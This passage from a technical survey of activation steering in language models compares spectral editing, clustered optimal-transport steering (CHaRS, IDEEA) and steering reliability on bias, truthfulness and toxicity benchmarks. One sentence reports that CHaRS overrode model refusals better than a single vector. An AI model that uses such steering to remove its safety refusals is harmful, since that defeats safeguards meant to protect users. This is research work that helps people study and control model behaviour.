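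BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for QA, contains questions about two people from different social groups. In one example, Anne Jensen asks to be paid in cash because she is undocumented, while Juana Contreras completes her tax form without trouble. The question is which of them is a citizen. The model can choose either person or "not known". Qiu and colleagues used only the questions whose text contains the answer, so "not known" is always wrong. They built the projections from 1,000 demonstrations and tested them on 5,246 other questions.

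In the table, the bias score reflects how often the model gives a biased answer when it names someone. The stereotype rate is the percentage of stereotypical answers to questions whose correct answer goes against the stereotype.

| Method on Llama 2 Chat 7B | Accuracy (%) | "Not known" (%) | Bias score (%) | Stereotype rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 43.02 | 19.6 | 5.8 | 52.0 |
| LoRA | 44.72 | 27.0 | 4.3 | 40.4 |
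| Linear editing | 43.80 | 18.5 | 6.1 | 51.9 |
| Nonlinear, squared exponential | 56.17 | 8.1 | 2.0 | 42.6 |
| Nonlinear, tanh | 48.06 | 11.3 | 7.3 | 51.8 |
| Nonlinear, ELU | 46.57 | 14.3 | 8.1 | 52.6 |

The paper's text and table give different starting points for the best result. In the text, "not known" answers fall from 27% and the stereotype rate falls from 54%, but the table lists 19.6% and 52.0%. The 27% is the figure for LoRA, so the text overstates the improvement. This error, too, remains in the final version.

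Linear editing has almost no effect, while the squared exponential raises accuracy by 13.15 points. Without editing, Llama 2 names someone 80.4% of the time and is right in 53.5% of those cases. With editing, it names someone 91.9% of the time and is right in 61.1% of those cases. About half of the gain comes from answering more often, which would have raised accuracy to 49.2% even at the original success rate. The other 7 points come from choosing the right person more often.

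The distinction matters because steering can change a model's willingness to answer as well as its preferences. In *Beyond Bias Scores*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) also used a kind of projection, removing the component of each activation along a difference-of-means direction, and tested the effect on BBQ. In a sample of 1,500 questions whose text contained the answer, 20.8% of the model's answers changed incorrectly to "not known". Spectral editing had the opposite effect. A model that rarely answers "not known" might do worse on the BBQ questions where that answer is correct because the text doesn't settle the matter, but Qiu and colleagues did not test this.

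Another doubt is that some of what looks like bias in Llama 2 may just be poor reading or reluctance to answer. Llama 2 starts at only 43% on questions that state the answer, where guessing among three options would give 33%. Mistral 7B scores 94.6% without editing and 95.7% with the nonlinear version. On questions about gender identity, editing raised Llama 2's accuracy from 8% to 29%, which is still below chance.

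The accuracy gain did hold across models. Nonlinear editing added 7.5 points in Llama 2 13B, 12.2 in the 70B model, and 2.7 and 3.7 in the two Gemma models, though the researchers chose the function separately for each model. A model can also become both more accurate and more biased, as tanh and ELU each raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy and its bias score.

Qiu and colleagues also tested the projections built from BBQ on CrowS-Pairs, which compares the probabilities a model gives to stereotypical and non-stereotypical sentences. Llama 2 gave the stereotypical sentence the higher probability in 64.2% of pairs without editing, 64.1% with linear editing and 58.0% with nonlinear editing. The drop to 58.0% suggests that the effect extends beyond BBQ's question format. But random choices would give 50%, so general damage to the model could also lower this figure.

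### Side effects

Linear editing did little harm to Llama 2's performance on other tasks. The truthfulness edit changed its scores by less than 1 point on five tests of general knowledge, common sense and mathematics, and lowered its accuracy on ToxiGen, a test about toxic statements, by 1.6 points. The linear bias edit lowered none of these scores by more than about half a point.

Nonlinear editing did more damage, even though it changed only the last two layers. Llama 2's score on Natural Questions, which tests factual recall, fell by more than a third, from 22.83 to 14.90. The model also lost 5.9 points on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and between 1.2 and 1.6 points on MMLU and two mathematics tests. Its ToxiGen score improved by 5.2 points. The claim in the paper's summary that editing has only a limited effect on other abilities is fair for the linear version but not for the nonlinear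 one, which produced the large gain on BBQ.

Combining two goals is also difficult. When Qiu and colleagues pooled the truthfulness and bias demonstrations to build a single pair of projections, the nonlinear version kept most of its gain on BBQ, with 54.44% accuracy. But both versions lost the truthfulness gain, with MC1 at 36.84 for the linear version and 37.09 for the nonlinear one.

### Independent tests

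Two groups used linear spectral editing as a baseline for their own methods in 2026 and got very different results. Wang and colleagues tested it in six chat models on open-ended TruthfulQA questions, measuring the percentage of answers that were both true and informative.

| Model | Unsteered | ITI | Contrastive activation addition | Spectral editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 56.7 | 50.9 | 75.7 | 87.3 |
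| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.6 | 75.2 | 74.7 | 83.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.7 | 81.0 | 77.0 | 78.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.9 | 68.1 | 70.4 | 72.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.5 | 77.0 | 69.4 | 74.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 27.9 | 46.3 | 29.4 | 27.1 |

Spectral editing improved on the unsteered score by an average of 17.4%, the most of these methods, compared with 16.2% for ITI and 10.8% for contrastive activation addition. But spectral editing and ITI each beat the other on three models, and the gain on Llama 2 accounts for much of spectral editing's average.

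The 30-point jump in Llama 2 is much larger than the gain of 2 points or less that Qiu and colleagues found in free text. One likely reason is that Wang and colleagues built the projections from half of the TruthfulQA questions and tested them on the other half, while the projections in the original experiment had to transfer from HaluEval. Another is that most of the improvement came from fewer refusals. Refusals such as "I have no comment" fell from 36.5% of Llama 2's answers to 7.6%, while the percentage of true answers rose only from 93.7% to 98.2%.

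The method did much worse when the goal was to introduce a new attitude. Wang and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B left-leaning political statements and tried to make it produce right-leaning ones. The model did so 12.0% of the time without steering, 12.4% with spectral editing, 36.6% with ITI and 45.6% with contrastive activation addition. In a game about dividing money, spectral editing made the same model more competitive and more self-interested, but raised its preference for equal shares only from 0.085 to 0.107, while ITI raised it to 0.567. On harmful prompts, where the aim was to suppress unsafe responses, spectral editing raised the percentage of safe responses from 74.0% to 78.7%, about the same as the two additive methods.

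Xenos and colleagues found that spectral editing had almost no effect in three newer models. On a test of emotional tone, scored from 0 to 100, it raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 16.5 to 17.7, while a difference-of-means vector raised it to 58.6. On TruthfulQA, it raised Gemma 2 9B's score from 79.5 to 79.7, compared with 84.8 for the difference-of-means vector. But they edited only one layer in each model, layer 15 in Llama and layer 21 in the other two, whereas Qiu and colleagues edited up to the last 21 layers. The test is therefore a better measure of spectral editing in a setup that suits vector addition than of the method at its best.

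The geometry suggests another reason why spectral editing struggles to introduce a concept. A projection leaves the amount along each kept direction unchanged, so it cannot add what an activation lacks. Projecting (0, 2) onto the direction (1, 0) gives (0, 0), whereas adding (1, 0) gives (1, 2). Llama 2 can already answer many of the TruthfulQA questions that it declines, so removing whatever favours a refusal may be enough. When the model has to mention fishing in an answer about an unrelated subject, its activations may contain too little about fishing for a projection to preserve.

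Long conversations show the same contrast. Xenos and colleagues steered Qwen3 8B towards five unrelated concepts over 20 turns. With spectral editing, 98% of replies were still fluent at the end, but none of them expressed the concept. With the difference of means, about half of the replies expressed the concept throughout the conversation, but the proportion of fluent replies fell from 65% to 13%.

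## Clustered steering: a separate push for each group of activations

Toxic comments include insults, threats, obscenities and slurs, and a model may represent these in different regions of its activation space. A difference-of-means vector pushes every activation by the same amount in the same direction, which may suit none of the groups, as in the earlier four-pair example. Clustered steering sorts activations into groups and gives each group its own push.

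In *Adaptive Activation Steering*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) built an early version of clustered steering to make models more truthful. For each question, they subtracted the mean activation over false answers from the mean over true ones, then clustered these differences. They trained linear probes for each cluster and used the weights of the most accurate probes as steering vectors. During generation, they added every cluster's vectors, but more weakly where the probe already scored the activation as truthful.

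On TruthfulQA, this method raised the original Llama 7B's combined score for truth and informativeness from 23.1 to 42.3, compared with 31.6 for mean-centring and 29.9 for inference-time intervention (ITI) with a difference of means. The paper's headline gain of 142% is for truth alone. When the model had to choose the best of several answers, it scored 28.8% with this method and 28.7% with ITI. Since the method changes both the number of vectors and their strength, these figures don't show how much the clusters contributed.

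That method needs true and false answers to the same question. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its method, CHaRS, clusters the wanted and unwanted activations separately and then determines which clusters to pair.

### Forming clusters and pairing them

CHaRS forms its clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm. The user chooses the number of clusters, k, and the algorithm starts with k provisional centres. It assigns each activation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its assigned activations, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. The final centres are called centroids. Different starting centres can produce different clusters, so careful experimenters repeat the process with several random seeds.

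In the four-pair example, k-means with two clusters can recover the two groups. The unwanted centroids are (4, 0) and (0, 4), and the wanted ones are (2, 0) and (0, 2).

CHaRS pairs the clusters using optimal transport, the mathematics of moving material efficiently. Suppose a builder has several heaps of sand and several holes to fill. A transport plan is a table of how much sand goes from each heap to each hole, and the optimal plan takes the least total effort. In CHaRS, the heaps are the unwanted clusters and the holes are the wanted ones. The size of each heap or hole is that cluster's share of the activations, and the effort of moving one unit is the squared distance between the two centroids.

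The cheapest plan can change abruptly when the centroids move a little, so CHaRS uses entropic transport, which rewards spreading the sand out. If P_ij is the amount that goes from unwanted cluster i to wanted cluster j, and C_ij is the cost per unit, the plan minimises

Σ P_ij C_ij + ε Σ P_ij log P_ij.

As ε grows, the plan moves from close to the optimal plan without regularization towards one that splits every unwanted cluster among all the wanted clusters in proportion to their sizes. To find the plan, the Sinkhorn algorithm starts with a table of the values exp(−C_ij/ε). It rescales the rows so that their sums match the sizes of the unwanted clusters, then the columns so that their sums match the sizes of the wanted ones, and repeats until both match.

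In the example, the squared distance from (4, 0) is 4 to (2, 0) and 20 to (0, 2). The sharp plan sends each group to its own counterpart. The fully blurred plan sends half of each group to each wanted cluster, so the average destination is (1, 1) for both groups. With ε = 12, the median squared distance, about 79% of each group goes to its counterpart.

| Plan | Displacement of first cluster | Displacement of second cluster | Average |
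|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | (−2, 0) | (0, −2) | (−1, −1) |
| ε = 12 | (−2.42, 0.42) | (0.42, −2.42) | (−1, −1) |
| Fully blurred | (−3, 1) | (1, −3) | (−1, −1) |

All three plans average to the difference of means, and this turns out to be true in general.

### From clusters to a push for each activation

The theory behind CHaRS starts with two Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions that have the same shape and spread but different means. Shifting every point by the difference of means turns one distribution into the other with the least overall movement. Ordinary steering applies this same shift, so it is optimal transport assuming that the wanted and unwanted activations each form a single cloud and that the two clouds have the same shape.

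Abdullaev and colleagues instead model each set as a mixture of several Gaussians. Exact transport between mixtures has no general formula, so they use a simpler form that pairs whole Gaussians and then moves the points within each pair. They also assume that paired Gaussians have the same shape, so each movement is just a shift from one centroid to the other.

An unwanted cluster can go to several wanted ones, so CHaRS uses its average destination. If a_i is the centroid of unwanted cluster i, p_i is the cluster's share of the unwanted activations, and b_j is the centroid of wanted cluster j, the displacement is

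D_i = Σ_j (P_ij / p_i) b_j − a_i.

A new activation x may lie between clusters, so its push is a weighted mix of their displacements:

d(x) = Σ_i r_i(x) D_i.

The routing weights r_i(x) add up to 1. Each is proportional to p_i exp(−‖x − a_i‖² / s), so larger and nearer clusters get more weight. The number s sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. In the released code, s is the median squared distance from x to the centroids. The steered activation is x + αd(x).

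Suppose the activation (4, 1) has weights of 0.9 and 0.1. With the sharp plan and α = 1, its push is 0.9 × (−2, 0) + 0.1 × (0, −2) = (−1.8, −0.2). This moves the activation to (2.2, 0.8), close to its wanted partner at (2, 0.5), whereas the difference of means would move it to (3, 0).

With one cluster on each side, the centroids are the overall means and the routing weight is always 1. Every activation then gets the same push, the mean of the wanted activations minus the mean of the unwanted ones, so CHaRS is the same as the difference-of-means method.

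### Mean-AcT and Linear-AcT

The main rival to CHaRS on toxicity comes from Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, who also treat steering as optimal transport but without clusters. Their simpler method, Mean-AcT, adds the difference of means. Linear-AcT also rescales, treating each entry of the activation separately. It sorts that entry's unwanted values and its wanted values, pairs the smallest with the smallest and so on, and fits a straight line,

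T(a) = ωa + β,

that comes as close as possible to turning the first list into the second.

In the four-pair example, the fitted line for both entries is T(a) = a/2, which maps every unwanted activation exactly to its wanted partner. Simple rescaling can therefore sometimes handle groups that need different corrections, without clusters. But Linear-AcT changes each entry based only on that entry's value, so it fails if two groups share a value in an entry and need different corrections there.

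Rodríguez and colleagues fit an edit to each layer in order, running the model again with the earlier edits in place before fitting the next, so that each edit accounts for the ones before it. A strength λ between 0 and 1 blends the original activation with the transformed one. When suppressing a behaviour, they leave any value outside the range of the fitting examples unchanged.

They also report that the values of most individual entries have a distribution with a single peak, which is why they consider a straight line adequate. This doesn't rule out clusters, because groups that are well separated in thousands of dimensions can still overlap in every entry.

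### The toxicity experiment with CHaRS

Abdullaev and colleagues compared CHaRS with Linear-AcT on 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings, some of which tend to lead to toxic continuations. They fitted both methods layer by layer. They used a classifier to estimate how many continuations were toxic, with Llama 3 8B as a second judge.

| Model and method | Toxic, classifier (%) | Toxic, model judge (%) | Wikipedia perplexity | MMLU (%) |
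|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, unsteered | 2.93 | 10.77 | 14.40 | 53.03 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Linear-AcT | 0.67 | 4.60 | 14.62 | 51.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B, CHaRS | 0.53 | 3.63 | 15.06 | 50.69 |
| Llama 3 8B, unsteered | 4.80 | 14.60 | 9.17 | 65.52 |
| Llama 3 8B, Linear-AcT | 1.93 | 7.73 | 9.32 | 64.64 |
| Llama 3 8B, CHaRS | 1.23 | 4.80 | 9.85 | 64.48 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, unsteered | 3.43 | 10.27 | 10.13 | 74.26 |
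| Qwen2.5 7B, Linear-AcT | 1.80 | 6.10 | 10.36 | 73.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, CHaRS | 1.03 | 4.97 | 10.61 | 73.41 |

Toxicity, as measured by the classifier, was 21%, 36% and 43% lower with CHaRS than with Linear-AcT in the three models. The Gemma result is weak because the difference is between about five and seven toxic continuations per 1,000, and the spreads between runs overlap. A variant that keeps only the main directions in which the displacements differ did about as well as the full method.

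The paper says that CHaRS does not harm general ability relative to Linear-AcT, but its table suggests a small loss. In all three models, perplexity is higher and MMLU accuracy is lower with CHaRS than with Linear-AcT. In Gemma, CHaRS raised perplexity by 0.66 and Linear-AcT by 0.22. The text produced with CHaRS may therefore be less toxic partly because CHaRS pushes the activations harder, and the experiment did not compare the two methods at equal toxicity.

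CHaRS also overrode refusals better than a single vector did, though the best number of clusters followed no clear pattern. The toxicity experiment has no comparison with a plain difference of means, so it can't show what the clusters add.

### Why the displacements always average to the difference of means

Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, made the missing comparison, starting with a proof. If we weight each displacement by the size of its cluster, the average is the difference of means, whatever the transport plan. Let q_j be the share of the wanted activations in cluster j. Multiplying the formula for D_i by p_i and adding up over the clusters gives

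Σ_i p_i D_i = Σ_i Σ_j P_ij b_j − Σ_i p_i a_i.

Each wanted cluster receives exactly its own size, so the amounts P_ij arriving at cluster j add up to q_j. This turns the double sum into Σ_j q_j b_j:

Σ_i p_i D_i = Σ_j q_j b_j − Σ_i p_i a_i.

A centroid is the mean of its cluster, so the average of the centroids weighted by cluster size is the mean of the whole set. The right side is therefore the mean of the wanted activations minus the mean of the unwanted ones.

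The plan decides only how the clusters divide up this average push. Writing Δ for the difference of means, an activation's push differs from Δ by

d(x) − Δ = Σ_i (r_i(x) − p_i) D_i.

If the routing weights equal the cluster sizes, the right side is zero and the method is ordinary steering, however many clusters it has. In the example, both clusters have size 0.5, so an activation with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 is pushed by exactly Δ. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the push differs from Δ by (−0.8, 0.8). Clustering matters only when the routing gives some clusters much more weight than their size.

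### CHaRS at its default settings

The released code for the toxicity experiment forms four clusters from the average activation of each comment. Makarov measured the routing weights in two small base models, Google's Gemma 2 2B and IBM's Granite 3.1 2B, and found that the weights stay close to the cluster sizes. For a typical token, the distance term weighted the nearest cluster only 1.11 to 1.29 times as heavily as the farthest, and the average push was within 3% of the difference of means.

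The cause is that the clusters are fitted to activations averaged over whole comments, while steering moves the activations of single tokens. The averages lie close together and far from any one token's activation, so they are all about equally far from it.

Makarov then ran CHaRS at every layer with the released code and compared it with Mean-AcT. Because failing to find a difference does not show equivalence, Makarov counted the methods as equivalent only if the whole 90% interval for the difference fell within limits set in advance, 10% for toxicity and 2% for perplexity. The methods were equivalent in all eight tests, which covered two models, two strengths and both measures. When Makarov steered only one layer at a strength of 2, CHaRS and the difference of means produced identical text for about half of the prompts.

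The CHaRS paper reports 0.53% toxic continuations for CHaRS on Gemma and 0.67% for Linear-AcT, a 21% advantage. Makarov found no such advantage in the replication, which weakens the claim. Rodríguez and colleagues had also reported 0.56% for Linear-AcT and 0.54% for Mean-AcT on the same model, both close to the CHaRS result. Most of the 21% advantage therefore comes from the CHaRS paper's higher figure for Linear-AcT.

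The larger gains on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B remain untested because Makarov's graphics card had only 8 GB of memory. The replication also differed from the original in how it picked tokens and scored toxicity. Steering every layer of Gemma raised perplexity 3 to 17 times as much as expected from the published figures, though those were measured on different text. The one exception in the single-layer tests was on Granite at a strength of 3, where the default settings, with clusters built from each comment's last token, left 34% less toxicity than the matching difference of means.

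### A more selective version

The proof suggests how to make clusters matter. Makarov built the clusters from individual tokens, about 30,000 on each side, increased their number to 32, and used a sharp plan. Most importantly, Makarov made the routing weights fall off ten times as fast with squared distance. At the default setting, the distance term can favour one of the nearer clusters over another by a factor of at most 2.7. The faster fall-off raises that limit to about 22,000. Even so, the cluster with the most weight had only about a third of the total on average.

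The table compares each of four versions to a difference of means built from the same kind of activations, all at one layer. The toxicity columns show the change in average toxicity at strengths of 2 and 3. The last column shows the change in perplexity at a strength of 3, with the strength of the difference of means adjusted so that both methods leave the same toxicity.

| Version | Gemma toxicity (2 / 3) | Granite toxicity (2 / 3) | Perplexity at equal toxicity (Gemma / Granite) |
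|---|---|---|---|
| CHaRS defaults | +5% / +2% | +1% / +1% | −1.4% / −0.3% |
| Selective, 32 clusters | −16% / −39% | −29% / −61% | −7.2% / −12.5% |
| Selective, 4 clusters | −16% / −31% | −1% / −18% | −2.9% / +1.9% |
| Nearly constant push | −22% / −30% | −14% / −29% | −2.0% / −7.5% |

At a strength of 3, the selective version with 32 clusters left 37–39% less toxicity than the difference of means on Gemma and 51–61% less on Granite, across three random seeds. These are reductions in the small amount of toxicity that remains after difference-of-means steering. Out of 3,000 continuations of fairly toxic prompts, the main classifier rated 50 as probably toxic with the difference of means and 26 with the selective version on Gemma, compared with 128 and 30 on Granite. Without steering, it rated about 465 as probably toxic on Gemma and 615 on Granite.

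At the same strength, the selective version was less fluent than the difference of means, with 17% higher perplexity on Granite. But the difference of means matches the selective version's toxicity only at a strength of about 3.7 on Gemma and 4.4 on Granite, where it is less fluent than the selective version. Strong steering (a strength of 3) raised perplexity by 23–37% on non-toxic prompts with every method, so a developer who needs only mild steering has little reason to use clusters.

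#### How far the gain depends on the classifier

The main classifier was trained on the same collection of comments that Makarov used to build the steering maps, so the maps may remove exactly what it detects. Gains were smaller on two classifiers trained on other data. On Granite at a strength of 3, the selective version's advantage was 61% on the main classifier, 18% on one trained on offensive tweets, and 56% on one trained on ToxiGen, which contains subtler hate speech. On Gemma, the figures were 39%, 9% and 21%, and the last was not statistically significant.

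The gain on Gemma may therefore be mostly a reduction in swearing and slurs. Makarov also chose the settings partly from trial runs on the prompts later used for evaluation, which could inflate the results. However, the second model and further random seeds make a chance result less likely.

#### Whether different tokens need different pushes

The last row of the table is the most awkward result for clustered steering. This version uses the same 32 clusters and sharp plan, but its routing is very wide and it weights every cluster equally, regardless of size. Every token therefore gets almost the same push, yet toxicity was also about 30% lower than with the difference of means at a strength of 3. The push is 4–10% longer along the difference of means and points in a slightly different direction.

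Much of the gain may therefore come from a better single vector. On Granite, the selective version removed a further 32% of the toxicity that the difference of means leaves, but on Gemma the selective and nearly constant versions did not differ significantly. The two versions also differ in routing width and cluster weighting, so even the Granite result doesn't isolate the effect of treating tokens differently.

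The contents of the clusters may explain this. Most of the largest clusters contain function words such as "the" and other common words, while those with the longest displacements contain profanity, slurs and garbled strings. Giving every cluster equal weight increases the influence of the smaller, more toxic ones. The clusters seem to group tokens more by their role in a sentence than by the kind of abuse, so they provide little evidence that insults and threats occupy separate regions.

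Abdullaev and colleagues' evidence for separate regions comes from harmful requests. They clustered these by the activation at the last token and gave the clusters labels such as misinformation and malware. But many of their examples share an opening phrase, such as "Write a fake" or "Outline a plan", so the clusters may partly reflect wording.

The selective version pushes function words and punctuation 11–17% less than the difference of means does, but it doesn't push toxic words much harder. It also adds a sideways component that varies from token to token. Its effect varies by prompt. At a strength of 2 on Granite, its output was clearly less toxic than that of the difference of means on 10.2% of prompts and clearly more toxic on 7.0%.

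#### When the plan matters

With narrow routing, whether the method works depends on the choice of plan. When Makarov set ε to the median cost, as in the CHaRS code, the selective version produced repeated fragments at a strength of 3. The share of distinct four-word sequences in a continuation fell from about 0.9 to 0.53 on Gemma and 0.63 on Granite. Perplexity only partly reflected the damage, because loops of short words are easy to predict.

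The four-pair example shows how this could happen. A fully blurred plan moves both (4, 0) and (0, 4) to (1, 1), the average of the wanted activations, which lies between their two groups. Each activation loses whatever distinguished its cluster from the others. In a real model, that could include whether a token is a comma or a verb. Makarov found that the blurred plan added a large sideways push but did not test whether this caused the breakdown.

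These results show that a sharp pairing beats a blurred one, but they don't show that optimal transport is necessary. Makarov did not try simply pairing each toxic cluster with the nearest non-toxic one. Another useful test would be to steer with one fixed vector equal to the selective version's average push.

### Steering a compressed model

Developers often compress a model's weights to save memory, a process called quantization. This changes the activations, so a steering map made for the original model might not suit the compressed one. Makarov tested two common formats, 8-bit INT8 and 4-bit NF4.

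The selective version kept its advantage in both. At a strength of 3, it left 29–46% less toxicity than the difference of means on Gemma and 56–60% less on Granite. A map built on the original model also worked on the NF4 model without refitting. Reusing it added toxicity equal to at most 14% of what the difference of means left, so a developer could probably fit the map once and reuse it.

The averaging identity helps explain why clustered maps still work when the model is compressed. As long as the routing stays close to the cluster sizes, the average push stays close to the difference of means. At the default routing width, refitting on the NF4 model changed both the average push and the difference of means by 11–13%. Without weighting by size, the average push is much less stable, and changing the k-means random seed alone changed it by 12–29%.

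Compression can also affect toxicity directly. NF4 made the unsteered Granite model 12% more toxic. Gemma's toxicity rose 8%, but this increase was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

### IDEEA: choosing one direction for each input

CHaRS blends the displacements of all its clusters, while IDEEA (input-dependent steering via activation cluster matching) picks one. IDEEA comes from Wang and colleagues, who also tested spectral editing on six chat models. It builds on ITI and has four steps.

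1. Keep the attention heads whose linear probes best distinguish wanted from unwanted examples, as ITI does.
2. In each of these heads, use k-means to divide the wanted and unwanted activations into the same number of clusters, from two to six.
3. Pair each unwanted cluster with exactly one wanted cluster. Out of all possible pairings, choose the one whose directions are most alike, as measured by their average cosine similarity.
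4. For each new activation, choose one of these directions and add it, scaled as in ITI.

Six clusters on each side give 720 possible pairings, few enough to check them all. The four-pair example has only two. Pairing each group with its counterpart gives (−2, 0) and (0, −2), which have a cosine similarity of 0. The crossed pairing gives (−4, 2) and (2, −4), whose similarity is −0.8, so IDEEA chooses the first pairing.

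Wang and colleagues tried two rules for the last step. The nearest-cluster rule finds the centroid closest to the activation, wanted or unwanted, and uses the direction of its pair. The min-perp rule selects the direction with the smallest component perpendicular to the activation, to preserve as much of the original meaning as possible. For the activation (4, 1), both rules give (−2, 0).

A version of the averaging identity applies here too, because the unweighted average of the directions is the same for every one-to-one pairing. The paper equates this average with the difference of means, but the two are guaranteed to be equal only when all clusters are the same size. The error affects a shortcut for larger numbers of clusters, but the experiments did not need that shortcut.

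#### Results on truthfulness

The table gives the percentage of open-ended TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative. The middle column shows the best of the methods that use the same edit for every input.

| Model | Best fixed edit | IDEEA with min-perp |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 87.3 (spectral editing) | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.5 (spectral editing) | 79.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 81.0 (ITI) | 79.8 |
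| Llama 3 8B | 72.7 (spectral editing) | 81.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.0 (ITI) | 74.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 46.3 (ITI) | 57.2 |

Wang and colleagues report that IDEEA scored highest on four of the six models, but this counts the better of its two rules for each model. Min-perp alone scored highest on two. Min-perp's average improvement over the unsteered model was 34.2%, about twice the 17.4% for spectral editing, but the difference comes from Gemma 2 2B, where min-perp doubled a very low score. On the other five models, spectral editing's average improvement was slightly larger, at 21% compared with 20%.

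On Llama 2, the gain came from fewer refusals, as it had with spectral editing. Min-perp cut refusals from 36.5% of answers to 8.1%, while the share of true answers fell from 93.7% to 92.9%. On Llama 3, answers became more truthful and more informative, which is better evidence that choosing a direction for each input can help.

#### Other tasks

IDEEA did relatively well at introducing an attitude, a task on which spectral editing had done poorly. With min-perp, Llama 3 8B turned left-leaning statements into right-leaning ones 50.6% of the time, compared with 45.6% with contrastive activation addition. In the game about dividing money, the nearest-cluster rule did slightly better than ITI on average.

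On harmful prompts, the nearest-cluster rule raised the share of safe responses from 74.0% to 84.7%, while min-perp raised it to 78.9%, about the same as ITI. Adding a single feature from a sparse autoencoder raised it to 91.7%, but the same kind of method failed almost completely on the political task. Neither of IDEEA's rules was consistently better, so a developer would have to test both.

#### What the clusters contribute

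Pairing clusters one-to-one seems to help. When Wang and colleagues let each activation use its nearest wanted and nearest unwanted clusters without fixed pairs, the TruthfulQA score fell by an average of 3.3 percentage points compared with the nearest-cluster rule. Allowing different numbers of clusters for wanted and unwanted activations lowered it by another 4.1 points.

But their tests did not include a single fixed direction computed from the same pairs and used for every input. In Makarov's experiments, much of the gain came from a nearly constant push from the clusters. Some of IDEEA's advantage over ITI could likewise come from finding a better direction rather than from changing it between inputs.

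## Why one vector works on some inputs and fails on others

Clustered steering is based on the idea that different activations need different steering vectors. An average score can't test this, because a vector that helps most inputs and harms the rest can still raise the average. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin et al., 2024) measured the effect on each input separately and found that it varied widely and was often the opposite of the intended effect.

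### Measuring the effect on each input

Tan and colleagues built contrastive activation addition vectors for 40 datasets, mostly multiple-choice questions that a language model had written about an assistant's personality, opinions and attitude to risk. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat at layer 13 and Qwen1.5 14B Chat at layer 21. For each question, they took the logit of the answer that shows the target behaviour and subtracted the logit of the other answer. They repeated this at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results.

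The slope of the line is the steerability. If the logit difference is 0.5 at α = −1, 0 without steering and −0.5 at α = 1, the slope is −0.5, so adding the vector makes the behaviour less likely. The researchers call such inputs anti-steerable. Every behaviour had some anti-steerable inputs, and in several datasets they made up almost half. Most slopes for corrigibility lay around a single high value, while those for myopic reward fell into two separate groups.

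Part of the variation comes from the answer format. Although the datasets were balanced between "A" and "B" and between "Yes" and "No", the vectors worked better when the target answer had a particular letter or word. Corrigibility was easier to steer when the corrigible answer was "B", while steering on a self-awareness dataset worked better when the target answer was "A". The letter changes how far steering moves the answer, so correcting the model's preference for one letter before steering doesn't help. In many datasets, letters and words left much of the variation unexplained.

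The researchers also tested prompts with added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked on the original prompts usually still worked, but less well on average, especially in Qwen. They transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under the original and changed prompts. This is a problem for developers, who mostly want to steer a model towards behaviour it does not already show. The same datasets tended to be steerable in both models, which suggests that steerability depends more on the behaviour, or the way the questions test it, than on the model.

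### What predicts whether a vector will work

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun looked for the cause of this unreliability in the activations used to build each vector. The study covers 36 datasets but only one model, Llama 2 7B Chat, steered at layer 13. Braun built each vector from 250 contrastive pairs and tested it on 500 other questions. Steering moved about a third of all answers in the wrong direction, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

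One good predictor of how well steering worked was whether the paired differences pointed in similar directions. Braun measured this by averaging the cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the steering vector. Datasets with a higher average had larger steering effects and fewer reversals. Unlike the steering vector, this average depends on how the examples are paired.

The earlier four-pair example shows why agreement matters. The steering vector is (−1, −1), and the last two columns give the distance from each unwanted activation to its wanted partner before and after steering at α = 1.

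| Difference | Cosine similarity with (−1, −1) | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, −0.5) | 0.86 | 2.06 | 1.12 |
| (−2, 0.5) | 0.51 | 2.06 | 1.80 |
| (0, −2.5) | 0.71 | 2.50 | 1.80 |
| (0, −1.5) | 0.71 | 1.50 | 1.12 |

The average similarity is 0.70. Steering moves the input 46% closer to its partner in the pair most similar to the vector, but only 13% closer in the least similar pair. No pair is reversed, because all four similarities are positive. But if a new input needed a correction of (2, −1), which has a cosine similarity of −0.32 with the vector, steering would push it away from its target. A few such inputs in a large dataset would hardly change the average difference, so the vector would still push them the wrong way.

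The other predictor was how well the vector's direction separates wanted from unwanted activations. Braun projected both groups onto the line through their means and calculated

d′ = distance between the projected means / √(average of the two variances).

A large d′ means the groups lie far apart compared with their spread. In the four-pair example, d′ is about 2.5 and the projected groups don't overlap. In Llama 2, the groups were clearly separate for the most steerable datasets and overlapped heavily for the least steerable ones.

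The two answers can overlap along that line and still be separable along other directions in the model's activations. Training linear classifiers on the same activations produced directions with little or no overlap, even for behaviours that were hard to steer, though the separation was weaker for the less steerable datasets.

Both measures need only the training activations, so a developer could use them to spot a poor vector before generating any text. Agreement between the differences helps to predict which behaviours are steerable, but a prompt that increases agreement doesn't necessarily make a behaviour easier to steer. Braun compared seven kinds of training prompt, some with instructions or five worked examples. With instructions and no answer supplied, the differences agreed so closely that ten pairs gave nearly the same vector as 500. Yet no kind of prompt was consistently better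 at steering, and each moved between 29% and 43% of answers the wrong way.

Vectors from different prompts had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, yet they succeeded and failed on much the same datasets. Their effects on individual questions matched much less well and were sometimes opposed. Braun concludes that one straight direction is too simple for many behaviours. The results fit that explanation but don't rule out others, such as datasets that mix several behaviours under one name.

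### One direction, four tasks

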